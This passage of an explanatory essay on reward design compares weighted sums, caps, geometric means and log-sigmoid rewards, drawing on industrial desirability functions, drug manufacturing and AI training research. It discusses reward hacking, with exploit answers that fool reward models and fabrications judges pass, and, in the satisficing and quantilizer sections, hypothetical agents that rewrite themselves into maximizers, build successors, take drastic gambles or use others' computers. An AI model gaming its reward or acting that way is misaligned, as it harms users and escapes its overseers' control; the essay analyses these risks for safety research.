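E[d(Y)] ≈ d(mean) + ½ × d″(mean) × variance

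where d″ measures how the curve bends. Near a peak the curve bends downward and variation lowers the average score. Near a floor it can bend upward, and variation then raises the average score, because some items land inside the range by luck. The six repeats of the middle tire recipe were such a case. The approximation needs a curve without corners, so Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem exclude Derringer and Suich's. Taguchi's squared loss needs no approximation: its average is k times the squared distance of the mean from the target plus the variance.

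Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains systems on several rewards at once, has the same distinction. A return is the total reward from one complete attempt at a task, and scalarizing means combining several returns into one number. Developers can average each aspect's return over many attempts and then scalarize the averages (scalarized expected returns), or scalarize each attempt's returns and then average the results (expected scalarized returns). Suppose half of a chatbot's answers score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half score 0 and 1. Both averages are 0.5, so their geometric mean is 0.5, but every answer has an overall desirability of 0 because one of its scores is 0.

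A developer who wants each answer to be acceptable should therefore combine the scores separately for each answer, as rubric training does. The geometric mean then prevents an answer's helpfulness from making up for its lack of safety. But training still maximizes an average over answers, so good answers can make up for a bad one. A model that writes nine answers with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0 averages 0.9, more than a model whose answers all score 0.85.

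### The chance of meeting every specification

The ICH Q8 guideline asks drug manufacturers to define a "design space", the set of operating conditions that give assurance of quality. John Peterson, a statistician at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, argued in Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010) that the usual methods cannot show how much assurance they give, because they focus on average results. If a property's predicted average lies exactly on its limit and batches scatter evenly around it, half of them fail. With several properties, the risk of failing at least one specification can be considerable even when each average is comfortably within its limit. If a batch has a 90% chance of meeting each of four specifications, its chance of meeting all four is 66% when the failures are independent. Otherwise, it can range from 60% to 90%, depending on how often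 the failures coincide.

Peterson's example is an early study of how to synthesize a drug ingredient. The chemists could vary the temperature, pressure, amount of catalyst and reaction time. They needed to get purity above 95% and keep one impurity and two unwanted forms of the molecules below set limits. At the best settings, a batch had only about a 60% to 70% chance of meeting all four requirements.

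Engineers can instead maximize this chance directly. They fit equations to the experimental data, then simulate many future batches with random variation in the process and different plausible values for the equations' constants. They estimate the chance as the share of simulated batches that meet every specification. The simulation includes correlations between properties, so the estimate also accounts for failures that coincide. Analysts can add hypothetical data to see what would raise the chance most. In the synthesis study, a larger experiment together with 30% less process variation would have raised it to 95% or more at the better settings.

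In a course on experimental design, Buyske (2017) describes a second case from the pharmaceutical industry. Pierre Lebrun and colleagues studied how to spray-dry a drug for inhalation. At their optimum, the average prediction for each of the five properties meets its specification.

| Property | Specification | Predicted average | Middle 75% of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (%) | above 80 | 81 | 75 to 94 |
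| Moisture (%) | below 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.89 |
| Inhalable fraction (%) | above 60 | 65 | 49 to 85 |
| Compressibility index | below 15 | 9.0 | 6.2 to 11.5 |
| Hausner ratio (powder flow) | below 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.07 to 1.13 |

Yet the researchers' design space includes every setting with more than a 43.7% chance of meeting all five. Other processes vary less. In *Response surfaces, blocking, and split-plots*, Peterson found a chance of at least 87% throughout a cautiously drawn region of acceptable averages in a corrected case study of an oven process.

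The tire data lie between these cases. Steuer lists the typical errors of Derringer and Suich's equations, for example 5.6 for abrasion and 328.7 for modulus. At their optimum, all four predicted averages are within the limits. But if the equations are right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 22% of compounds would fail. Most of the risk comes from modulus, which has an 18% chance of falling below the floor of 1,000, even though its predicted average of 1,300 gets a perfect score.

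This is a drawback of capping the score of an average. Once the predicted modulus reaches 1,300, adding a safety margin doesn't raise the score. Scoring each outcome and then averaging the scores does reward a margin. With the same scatter, the mean score is about 0.67 for an average modulus of 1,300 and about 0.89 for NIST's 1,571. A developer can therefore use a cap and still reward reliability by applying the cap to each outcome.

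Engineers can also combine desirability with the probability of success. TIBCO's *Bayesian Reliability Optimization for Continuous Response Example* uses the tire data to demonstrate software that finds the recipe most likely to achieve an overall desirability above a threshold the engineer chooses.

### Errors in the fitted equations

A search for the best predicted product tends to favor settings where the prediction is too optimistic. To measure this effect, Steuer treated Derringer and Suich's fitted equations as the truth and simulated their 20-run experiment 1,000 times with random errors. In each simulation, Steuer fitted new equations and used them to find the best predicted recipe. Most of these recipes were close to the true optimum, but about 5% were far away, and many of those had a true overall desirability of 0. The cause was the large random error in modulus, which sometimes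 produced a badly wrong equation.

Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem say the method's main drawback is that it ignores prediction error, so engineers compare two overall scores as if both were exact. They propose reporting the region of settings whose average desirability does not differ significantly from the best. *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Optimal Operating Conditions in Response Surface Methodology* (2007) proposes a similar region, which analysts can find by simulating the experiment many times and recording where the optimum falls. That method assumes there is only one best setting, but in one of Steuer's examples with two input variables, the best settings form a circle.

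These repairs show how uncertain an answer is, but engineers test the answer itself with a confirmatory run, in which they make the compound and measure it. A recipe with a true desirability of 0 would probably fail the first such run.

### How far the comparison with AI training holds

The tire engineers varied the amounts of silica, silane and sulfur, made 20 compounds and measured each one. Their abrasion index is also a proxy, because it measures wear in a laboratory and drivers care about wear on the road. But changing the amounts of three ingredients offers few ways to raise the index without making the rubber more durable. A language model has billions of adjustable parameters and can produce an enormous variety of answers, which a reward model or judge scores. Training can therefore find answers that score well only because the scorer is wrong.

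No combining rule can correct such a score. If a judge scores a false but confident answer 0.9 for accuracy, the geometric mean has no low score to penalize. Searching over more answers makes this worse. If a judge mistakenly passes 1% of unacceptable answers, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 will pass and a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will. Reinforcement learning then makes answers of that kind more common. Steuer's misplaced optima came from random errors in a single experiment, while a model in training can trigger the same judging error thousands of times.

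Confirmatory runs are also harder in AI. People, or a scorer that played no part in training, must evaluate the trained model's answers, because reusing the same reward model would repeat its mistakes and hide a decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured. A tire company can also test the one recipe it plans to produce, whereas users will ask a chatbot questions that no test included. Peterson warns that even in manufacturing, an unmeasured variable can change and make the predicted success rate too optimistic.

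The criticisms of the arithmetic apply to AI training with little change. The floors still determine how much of one aspect makes up for a loss in another, a set of answers that all score 0 still doesn't show which direction is better, and a good average can still hide bad answers. Corners in the desirability functions matter less, because algorithms such as GRPO use the reward's value, not its slope.

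The industrial evidence for desirability functions applies best where measurements are reliable, as with word counts, required formats or math problems with known solutions. In the training run that Yuan and colleagues studied, a geometric mean of the three rewards would have given a score of 0 to the answers that were short and neatly formatted but wrong.

The industrial studies offer much less guidance on learned proxies. The tire experiment capped the abrasion index at 170 because more resistance had no practical value, not because the index stopped tracking wear above that level. A cap on a reward model's score would have to guard against that kind of divergence, and none of these industrial studies tested whether a cap can.

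## What the mathematics says about capped and all-must-pass rewards

Whether a cap or an all-must-pass rule can limit the damage from a faulty proxy depends partly on the marginal reward, which is how much the reward rises for the next small improvement in an aspect. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so it pushes hardest where the marginal reward is highest.

### What the next improvement earns

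In a weighted sum, each extra unit of an aspect adds the same amount to the reward, namely the aspect's weight. With a cap, this holds up to a set level, and units above that level add nothing. In both cases, the reward for one aspect doesn't depend on the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a reward for a tool-using agent that added points for correctness and for grounding, and subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and extra actions. Because the sum rewarded good qualities without requiring all of them, the agent could earn the grounding points with a wrong answer.

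The geometric mean works differently. The logarithm of overall desirability is the average of the logarithms of the k separate scores:

log D = (log d₁ + log d₂ + … + log dₖ) / k

The slope of log d is 1/d, so a small rise in score i raises log D at a rate of 1/(k × dᵢ). Multiplying by D gives the rate for D itself:

marginal pay for aspect i = D / (k × dᵢ)

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for the reward of a language model that modifies drug molecules. The lowest score has the smallest denominator, so improving the weakest aspect raises the reward most. The table compares the rules for an answer that scores 0.9 on one aspect and 0.3 on another.

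| Combining rule | Pay per unit for the aspect at 0.9 | Pay per unit for the aspect at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average with a cap at 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |

Under the geometric mean, raising the weak score from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts overall desirability from 0.52 to 0.60, while raising the strong score from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.55. But equal percentage increases have equal effects, so a 10% rise in either score, to 0.33 or 0.99, lifts overall desirability to 0.545.

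The reward for improving a raw property also depends on the desirability function. With a straight-line function and a floor at L, an extra unit of the property raises log D by 1/(k × (Y − L)) until the property reaches its target. In the tire experiment, where the abrasion floor was 120, an extra point of abrasion resistance raises log D four times as much at 130 as at 160, and below the floor it has no effect.

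Because of the factor D in the formula, the effect of improving one aspect also depends on the others. If the tool-using agent's reward were the geometric mean of correctness and grounding, better grounding would not raise the reward for a wrong answer. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a system to choose and order recommended items, uses a geometric mean because it is sensitive to low scores, but replaces very low scores with a small positive number, much as Kuhn's package can do with zeros. It also states that the method does not guarantee improvement on every objective. Its scores are relative, with the worst result in each sampled group near 0 and the best near 1, so an acceptable result can still get a low score.

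The geometric mean is undefined for negative scores, which arise when developers measure each aspect relative to a group's average. For that case, Gao, Jeon and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum:

R = −(1/c) × log(exp(−c × x₁) + … + exp(−c × xₖ))

The constant c sets how strongly the weakest aspect dominates. For scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the weaker aspect receives 65% of the total weight when c is 1 and 99.8% when c is 10.

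### A reward for being good on every aspect

The scores in a geometric mean must have a meaningful 0 and 1, and reward-model scores have neither. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a suitable scale from the way developers train reward models. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

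P(first answer wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call an answer "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer for the same prompt. An answer with score r is therefore good with probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score and σ is the sigmoid (or logistic) function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

The next step is to decide what training should achieve. One natural goal is a model that writes what the starting model would write if it kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to

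starting probability × P(good)

Training with a KL penalty of strength β has a known ideal result. For any reward u, the final probability of each answer is proportional to

starting probability × exp(u / β)

At this optimum, the reward minus β times the logarithm of the ratio between the final and starting probabilities is the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving some probability from one answer to another would improve the total. With β = 1, the two expressions match if exp(u) = P(good), so the reward must be the logarithm of the probability of being good:

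u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Other values of β make the selection for good answers stronger or weaker.

Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. The raw reward is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. With β = 1, training on the raw reward therefore favors the second answer by a factor of about 10 relative to the starting model. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A learned reward model probably cannot tell two such answers apart reliably, so the raw reward produces a large shift from a difference that may be noise. The transformed reward still favors improving poor answers. Moving from a 1% to a 10% chance of winning multiplies an answer's relative probability by 11 under the raw reward and by 10 under the transformed one.

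The transformation acts as a soft cap. The transformed reward increases with the raw score at a rate of 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the probability that the answer is not good. This rate is close to 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and close to 0 far above it.

For several aspects, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues want the probability that an answer is good on all of them, and add the transformed rewards:

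u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₖ − rₖ,ref)

Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two aspects, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first answer and 0.818 × 99 = 81 for the second, so the two answers have the same sum of raw rewards. The first answer is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both aspects (0.81 versus 0.45), so the transformed reward is higher for this more balanced answer.

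This sum is the engineers' overall desirability in another form. If the desirability of each aspect is dᵢ = σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref), then

u = log d₁ + … + log dₖ = k × log D

An engineer would call these logistic desirability functions. Like Harrington's curves, they never reach 0, so no aspect has a strict veto. But the logarithm changes how training trades off one answer against another. By average desirability, a model with nine perfect answers and one failure scores higher than a model whose answers all score 0.85. If the failure scores 0.01, the first model's average logarithm is −0.46 and the second's is −0.16, so the consistent model gets the higher log reward.

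Gains on one aspect can still compensate for losses on another. Once an answer ties with the reference on one aspect, further improvement there can add at most log 2 to the reward, enough to offset a halving of the chance of being good on another. If an answer is far below the reference on both aspects, the reward is close to an ordinary sum, so gains on one aspect offset losses on the other almost one for one.

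Adding the logarithms corresponds to the chance of being good on everything only if the judgments are independent. For a given prompt and answer, whether people judge the answer helpful must not affect the chance that they judge it harmless. Overlapping criteria break this assumption. If two criteria both measure factual accuracy, an answer with a 50% chance of being accurate gets 0.25 for the pair instead of 0.5, as if accuracy had twice the weight.

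If the reference score is too low, the reward levels off while answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimate, separately for each prompt, the score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. A fixed threshold would mark different levels of quality for different prompts, because adding the same amount to every answer's score for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged.

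The reference also acts as a weight. An answer at the reference earns 0.5 per extra point, but lowering the reference by 2 points cuts this to 0.12, which shifts training toward the other aspects. However, the helpfulness reference is relative to the starting model, so if nearly all of that model's answers to a prompt are wrong, a wrong answer can count as good.

### When a cap protects

In the simplest case, real quality depends only on the proxy and peaks at a known value. Suppose

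real quality = x − x²/20

where x is the proxy. Quality rises to 5 at a proxy value of 10 and returns to 0 at 20. A system that pushes the proxy to 18 has a quality of only 1.8. If the developer caps the reward at 10 and the system stops there, quality stays at 5. A cap of 8 gives 4.8 and a cap of 14 gives 4.2, so a rough estimate of the proxy point is enough when the peak is flat. In this example the proxy misleads only above 10, and a cap at 10 removes the reward for going there.

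Usually, answers with similar proxy scores differ in quality. Suppose 79.9% of the starting model's answers are weak and score 0, 20% are good and score 4, and 0.1% are exploits, bad answers that fool the reward model into giving them 10. The formula for the ideal result of training, with β = 1, gives these shares:

| Reward | Weak | Good | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2% | 32% | 65% |
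| Cap at 7 | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| Cap at 4 | 7% | 93% | 0.5% |
| Cap at 2 | 35% | 65% | 0.3% |

The cap at 4 works even though exploits still score as well as good answers. If a bad answer has a higher proxy score than a good one, a cap cannot reverse their order, but it can make their scores equal. The KL penalty, however weak, then keeps the ratio of good answers to exploits at its starting value, here 200 to 1. Without the penalty, every mixture of good answers and exploits earns the same reward.

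A soft cap depends more on the penalty. With a reference score of 4 and β = 1, the log-sigmoid reward can at most double the ratio of exploits to good answers, and exploits end up at about 0.9%. With β = 0.1, that factor of 2 becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, leaving five exploits for each good answer. Lowering the reference to 0 reduces the factor to about 1.2, because good answers then already beat the reference 98% of the time. The reference therefore has to be low enough for good answers to exceed it comfortably.

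No cap helps when the errors lie within the rewarded range. Suppose 70% of the starting answers are weak, 20% are good and 10% are confident fabrications, and the good answers and fabrications both score 4. With β = 1, training raises the share of fabrications to 32%, and a cap at 4 changes nothing. A lower cap slows the rise of fabrications only by slowing the rise of good answers too. A cap is therefore useful only if the proxy's errors lie mainly above it, and checking this requires real quality judgments at several levels of the proxy.

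A one-sided cap also stops rewarding increases past the cap but doesn't prevent them. Suppose a developer gives no credit for length above 200 words, but the helpfulness score rises by 0.001 with each extra word. Answers will keep getting longer because each extra word still raises the total reward. A two-sided target can hold the length at 200 words if the penalty for each word above the target exceeds 0.001.

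The shape of the reward's peak determines whether the length stays on target. A penalty of 0.002 per word holds it at exactly 200 words. A squared penalty like Taguchi's has no slope at the target, so the length moves away until the penalty's slope matches the opposing pull. With a penalty of 0.00001 times the squared distance, answers settle at 250 words. Sharp corners cause trouble for engineers' search methods, but here they help keep the length on target.

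A two-sided target also penalizes unusually high proxy scores. In the first example, setting a target of 4 and deducting 1 point for each point of distance from it gives the exploits a score of −2, and they nearly vanish. But an excellent answer that deserves its score of 10 loses the same 6 points. A two-sided target does no more than a cap against an exploit or fabrication that scores exactly 4.

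### Aspects that nobody listed

A target can apply only to an aspect that someone has thought to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to the unmeasured aspects. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. An AI agent receives a proxy objective that covers only some of these attributes and optimizes it indefinitely.

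The first theorem is that if an agent settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute.

The second theorem shows that optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes people worse off than any given level, if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing benefits and rising costs for each attribute, with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the first condition.

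Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers list only revenue and engagement quality.

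Suppose the four values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and cannot fall below 0. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are 0, which gives a total of 14.1.

Both theorems assume that the proxy always increases with each listed attribute, but a capped reward stops increasing at the cap. If revenue and engagement add no reward above 5, an agent that stops there and wastes no resources leaves all four values at 5. With caps at 6, the four values total 19.5, and with caps at 7, they total 16. A cap can therefore protect an unlisted aspect by leaving resources for it. But the capped reward is just as high if diversity and well-being fall to 0, so the protection depends on the agent having no other reason to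 reduce them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies other than caps. The agent can leave the unlisted attributes unchanged, which is difficult if nobody knows what they are. Or people can update the proxy regularly, each time listing the attributes that yield the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement, which yield twice as much as the other two. Once all four attributes are at 5, they yield the same amount and it is time to stop.

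A cap at 5 builds this stopping point into the reward in advance, but working out that 5 is the right level requires knowing about the unlisted attributes. The second remedy also assumes that the agent reduces an unlisted attribute only when this helps a listed one. Without that assumption, the safest course in the model is to switch the agent off immediately.

### The case for weighted sums

Designers can get many of these benefits while still adding scores together. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend linear rewards with an argument from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell: designers can put any nonlinearity into the features, the quantities they add up. A capped length score is such a feature. The geometric mean can also be expressed this way, because its logarithm is a sum. Emmerich and Deutz observe that taking the logarithm also turns the Cobb–Douglas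 function, which economists use to describe preferences, into a linear expression. The log-sigmoid reward is likewise an equally weighted sum of transformed scores.

The weights of a linear reward are also easier to fit than the floors, targets and exponents of a desirability function. Shi and Knox have a person choose between pairs of hypothetical outcomes, such as a faster trip and a cheaper one. Each choice rules out the weights that would have ranked the pair the other way, and their method picks questions that cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of aspects.

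The method works only if some set of weights fits the person's preferences. Suppose a traveler with a budget of $20 prefers a 30-minute trip for $19 to a 10-minute trip for $21. For a linear reward to match this preference, a dollar must matter at least as much as 10 minutes. The same traveler prefers a 10-minute trip for $15 to a 30-minute trip for $10, so a dollar can matter at most as much as 4 minutes. No weights satisfy both conditions. Adding a feature for going over budget solves the problem, but the designer has to know about the budget.

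Shi and Knox recommend using several different proxies when an agent can game them, so that gaming them all at once requires behavior close to what people want. This argument fits an all-must-pass rule better than a sum, because under a sum the agent can increase its reward by gaming just one.

Weights are also easy to interpret, since a weight of 2 means that a unit of one aspect is worth two units of an aspect with a weight of 1. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that this interpretation can mislead when a judge model supplies the scores. They define a criterion's reward gain as the difference between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain, so if two criteria have equal weights and gains of 10 and 30, the second counts three times as much. With the language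 model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

When Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling every criterion to the same gain, using the true labels, the share of answer groups that the reward put in entirely the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. Their own method keeps the sum but limits the difference that any one criterion can make between two answers, using the typical low and high scores in each group. Bounding each criterion again improved the weighted sum, and the method ranked answers better than the others they compared.

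Unlike sums, capped rewards have the drawback of treating any score above the cap as equal to the cap. Emmerich and Deutz recommend that a combined score always rise when an option is at least as good on every aspect and better on one. A capped reward fails this test because, with caps of 10, answers scoring (10, 10) and (12, 12) tie. The geometric mean also fails it when one score is 0.

Fan and colleagues' results suggest how much information a hard threshold can discard. When they reduced the judge's scores to pass or fail, the share of groups ranked correctly fell from 75.3% to 31.4% because many answers tied. The sigmoid, a soft limit, gave 74.6%. The test counted every tie between unequal answers as an error and involved no training, so it measures the information lost but doesn't show how much protection a threshold provides.

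A compromise is to give a small reward for points above the cap, so that genuine improvements still count. In the earlier example with exploits, a rate of 0.01 per point above 4 gives exploits 0.06 more reward than good answers. This multiplies their relative frequency by 1.06 with β = 1 and by 1.8 with β = 0.1, so they remain rare.

### Trade-off curves that bend inward

In the earlier example of an inward-bending trade-off curve, no choice of weights ranked the balanced policy at (0.4, 0.4) above both lopsided ones at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gao, Jeon and colleagues make the same argument against weighted sums for molecules, whose properties they expect to conflict in this way.

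But a policy can also choose at random. Tossing a coin between the two lopsided policies gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy's (0.4, 0.4) on both aspects. If only averages matter, nothing is lost when the weighted sum excludes the balanced policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. If policies can make random choices, the set of achievable averages has no inward bends, and weighted sums can find every policy that cannot be improved on one aspect without getting worse on another. Without random choices, weighted sums may miss some of these policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes how to build the missing compromises by mixing policies. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds that such mixtures are enough even when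 people's satisfaction is a nonlinear function of the averages, as long as it rises with each one.

Language models choose their words at random, so this reply applies to them, but only to averages. A model can have good average scores and still produce unacceptable outputs, as with the chatbot whose answers were each either helpful or safe, but not both. Similarly, a chemist needs one molecule with both properties, not two molecules with one each. If the developer combines the scores for each output with a rule that penalizes imbalance, the (0.4, 0.4) policy is the best of the three.

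Even with averages, a tiny change in the weights can also completely change which action maximizes a weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues consider two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Mixing them gives every compromise on the straight line between these points. With equal weights, all the mixtures tie at 0.5. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the sum is highest when the second action is chosen every time.

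Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value of each aspect. It resembles the version of goal programming that minimizes the largest shortfall, with the best achievable values as the goals. Tchebycheff scalarization selects (0.5, 0.5) when the weights are equal and (0.6, 0.4) when the first aspect has twice the weight of the second.

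A KL penalty reduces this difficulty for language models. If the starting model chooses each action half the time and the penalty strength β is 0.1, training with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 makes it choose the second action 53% of the time, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raise that to 77%. Changing the weights therefore shifts the compromise gradually, although the result also depends on the starting model and β.

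## Whether agents that aim for good enough stop optimizing: arguments and simulations

A cap limits the reward an agent can earn, but an agent close to the cap may still have reason to keep working. A satisficing agent settles for an option that meets its standard, which gives it a way to stop. Researchers have debated whether such an agent would stop, and have tested several designs in small simulated worlds.

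### Simon's stopping rule

The idea dates from 1955, when Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed that a person can choose using only an aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. The person examines the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Economists had pictured a person who ranks every possible outcome and picks the best, but Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated situations. He called his alternative satisficing in a second paper the following year.

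Suppose a homeowner would accept $15,000 for a house. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, although any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answers this objection by noting that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Looking for a good option instead of the best one can also save a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for a clearly good result, he could cut the search in each of two positions to fewer than 100 lines of play.

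The rule extends to several aspects without weights. Someone comparing jobs can set a minimum level for each of salary, climate and prestige, and a job is satisfactory only if it meets all of them. In reward design, this corresponds to setting a floor for each aspect and requiring every floor to be met.

Simon let the levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find, so that a search usually ends with some option but not with many. However, a rising level weakens the limit on effort, because an agent that raises its standard after every success keeps looking for something better, much as a maximizer does.

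Using a threshold also doesn't prove that an agent is satisficing. Simon's appendix works out the acceptance prices that maximize the expected sale price. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On the last day the seller has to take the offer, which will be $15,000 on average. The seller should therefore accept anything above $15,000 on the second day and anything above $16,250 on the first. A seller who follows this rule maximizes the expected price by taking the first offer that is good enough.

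According to Simon, people satisfice because they lack the knowledge and computing power to do better. A machine that can search easily has less need to stop early, so its designers would have to build in a stopping rule.

### Why a capped score can reward endless effort

Maximizing a capped score is different from satisficing. Suppose an agent must make ten good parts and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It has made the parts and is 99% sure that all of them are good, so its expected reward is 0.99. Another inspection, with any needed repairs, would raise the chance of success to 0.999, and one more would raise it to 0.9999. Each inspection adds a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore keeps inspecting, while a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.95 has already stopped.

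Penalizing effort can solve this. If each inspection reduces reward by 0.001, the first is worth doing because it adds 0.009, but the second would add only 0.0009, so the agent stops. This works only for effort that the designers thought to penalize. If the agent can use other people's computers to check the parts without losing reward, it still has a reason to do so.

The cap does make risky schemes less attractive. Once the expected reward is 0.99, no plan can add more than 0.01, so a drastic plan with a 2% chance of failure is worse than stopping. With an uncapped reward of 0.1 per part, the same plan would have an expected reward of 98 if it yielded 1,000 parts when it worked, against about 1 for stopping at ten. But even under the cap, a drastic plan that fails only once in 10,000 attempts beats stopping. Extra parts add no reward under the cap, so the agent chooses whichever plan is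 most likely to succeed.

### Do satisficers become maximizers?

Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer may be no safer than a maximizer. In Armstrong's example, an agent values each paperclip equally and is satisfied with an expected total of nine. Once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, it has no reason to make more or recount them.

But before it reaches its target, the agent has to choose a way of getting there. An agent that maximizes the number of paperclips, U, always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes another one. In general, then,

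E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

where E is the expected value. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and it can easily rewrite itself, turning into a maximizer is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that unless very good rules forbid every version of this move, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

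The inequality holds for equally capable agents that nobody punishes for being maximizers, but it matters to a satisficer only while the satisficer is below its target. One reader objected that a satisficer whose expected result is already high enough could stay as it is. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not.

A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5 on average, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and so expect 9 on average. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the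 toss.

The example depends on the target being the best average any strategy can achieve. With a target of 8.5, Sally would have no reason to change. She also wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a complete strategy in advance and stick to it. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer that can commit in this way would behave like a maximizer anyway, but that follows only when a single strategy meets the target. When several do, the agent needs another rule to choose among them.

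Armstrong's definition doesn't specify how an agent chooses among plans that meet the target, and that choice affects how often it creates a maximizer. Suppose 1,000 plans would meet the target and 20 of them create a maximizer. An agent that chooses at random creates one 2% of the time. An agent that considers the shortest plans first may do so far more often, because "start a program that makes as many paperclips as possible" is a short plan. The argument shows that satisficing permits an agent to become a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than the post's title. Other readers pointed out that forbidding self-modification would not be enough to prevent this, because the agent could build a separate maximizer that carries on after the agent is satisfied.

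A target for the expected total leaves the choice among satisfactory plans open, and it also permits extreme gambles. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it satisfies Armstrong's agent although it almost certainly yields nothing. Capping each outcome at 9 before averaging removes the appeal of this gamble, and an agent with that cap would have no use for a successor that takes it. But Armstrong regards such an agent as already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. This is the agent that would count its paperclips obsessively, because it keeps seeking greater certainty.

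Setting targets for several quantities might help, because maximizing one of them could make it impossible to reach the others. Armstrong answered that two targets reduce to one, which is for the smaller of the two surpluses over the targets to have an expected value above 0. This single target is stricter than the original pair. If a coin toss decides which quantity has a surplus of 3 and which falls short by 1, both average a surplus of 1, but the smaller surplus is always −1. An agent could still maximize the smaller surplus, though. Another reader replied that with hundreds of targets, an agent would find it harder to meet them all while ruining something that nobody had listed.

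### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which fills the gap in the definition with a specific rule for choosing an action. The designers start with a base distribution that gives the probability of each possible action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen share q. It then picks one at random, in proportion to its base probability. If the base distribution describes a person's behavior and q = 0.1, the quantilizer samples from the top 10% of what that person might do.

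The rule limits how much more likely any action can become. An action in the top share has its probability divided by q, and other actions drop to 0, apart from one at the boundary that may keep part of its probability. So for every action a,

quantilizer's probability of a ≤ (base probability of a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and summing over all actions gives the main guarantee that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The cost can be any nonnegative quantity, including a harm that nobody has measured or thought of.

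Suppose 90% of the plans a person might choose are mediocre and score 10 on a proxy, 9.9% are good and score 20, and 0.1% are exploits that score 100 but do 1,000 points of damage the proxy doesn't measure.

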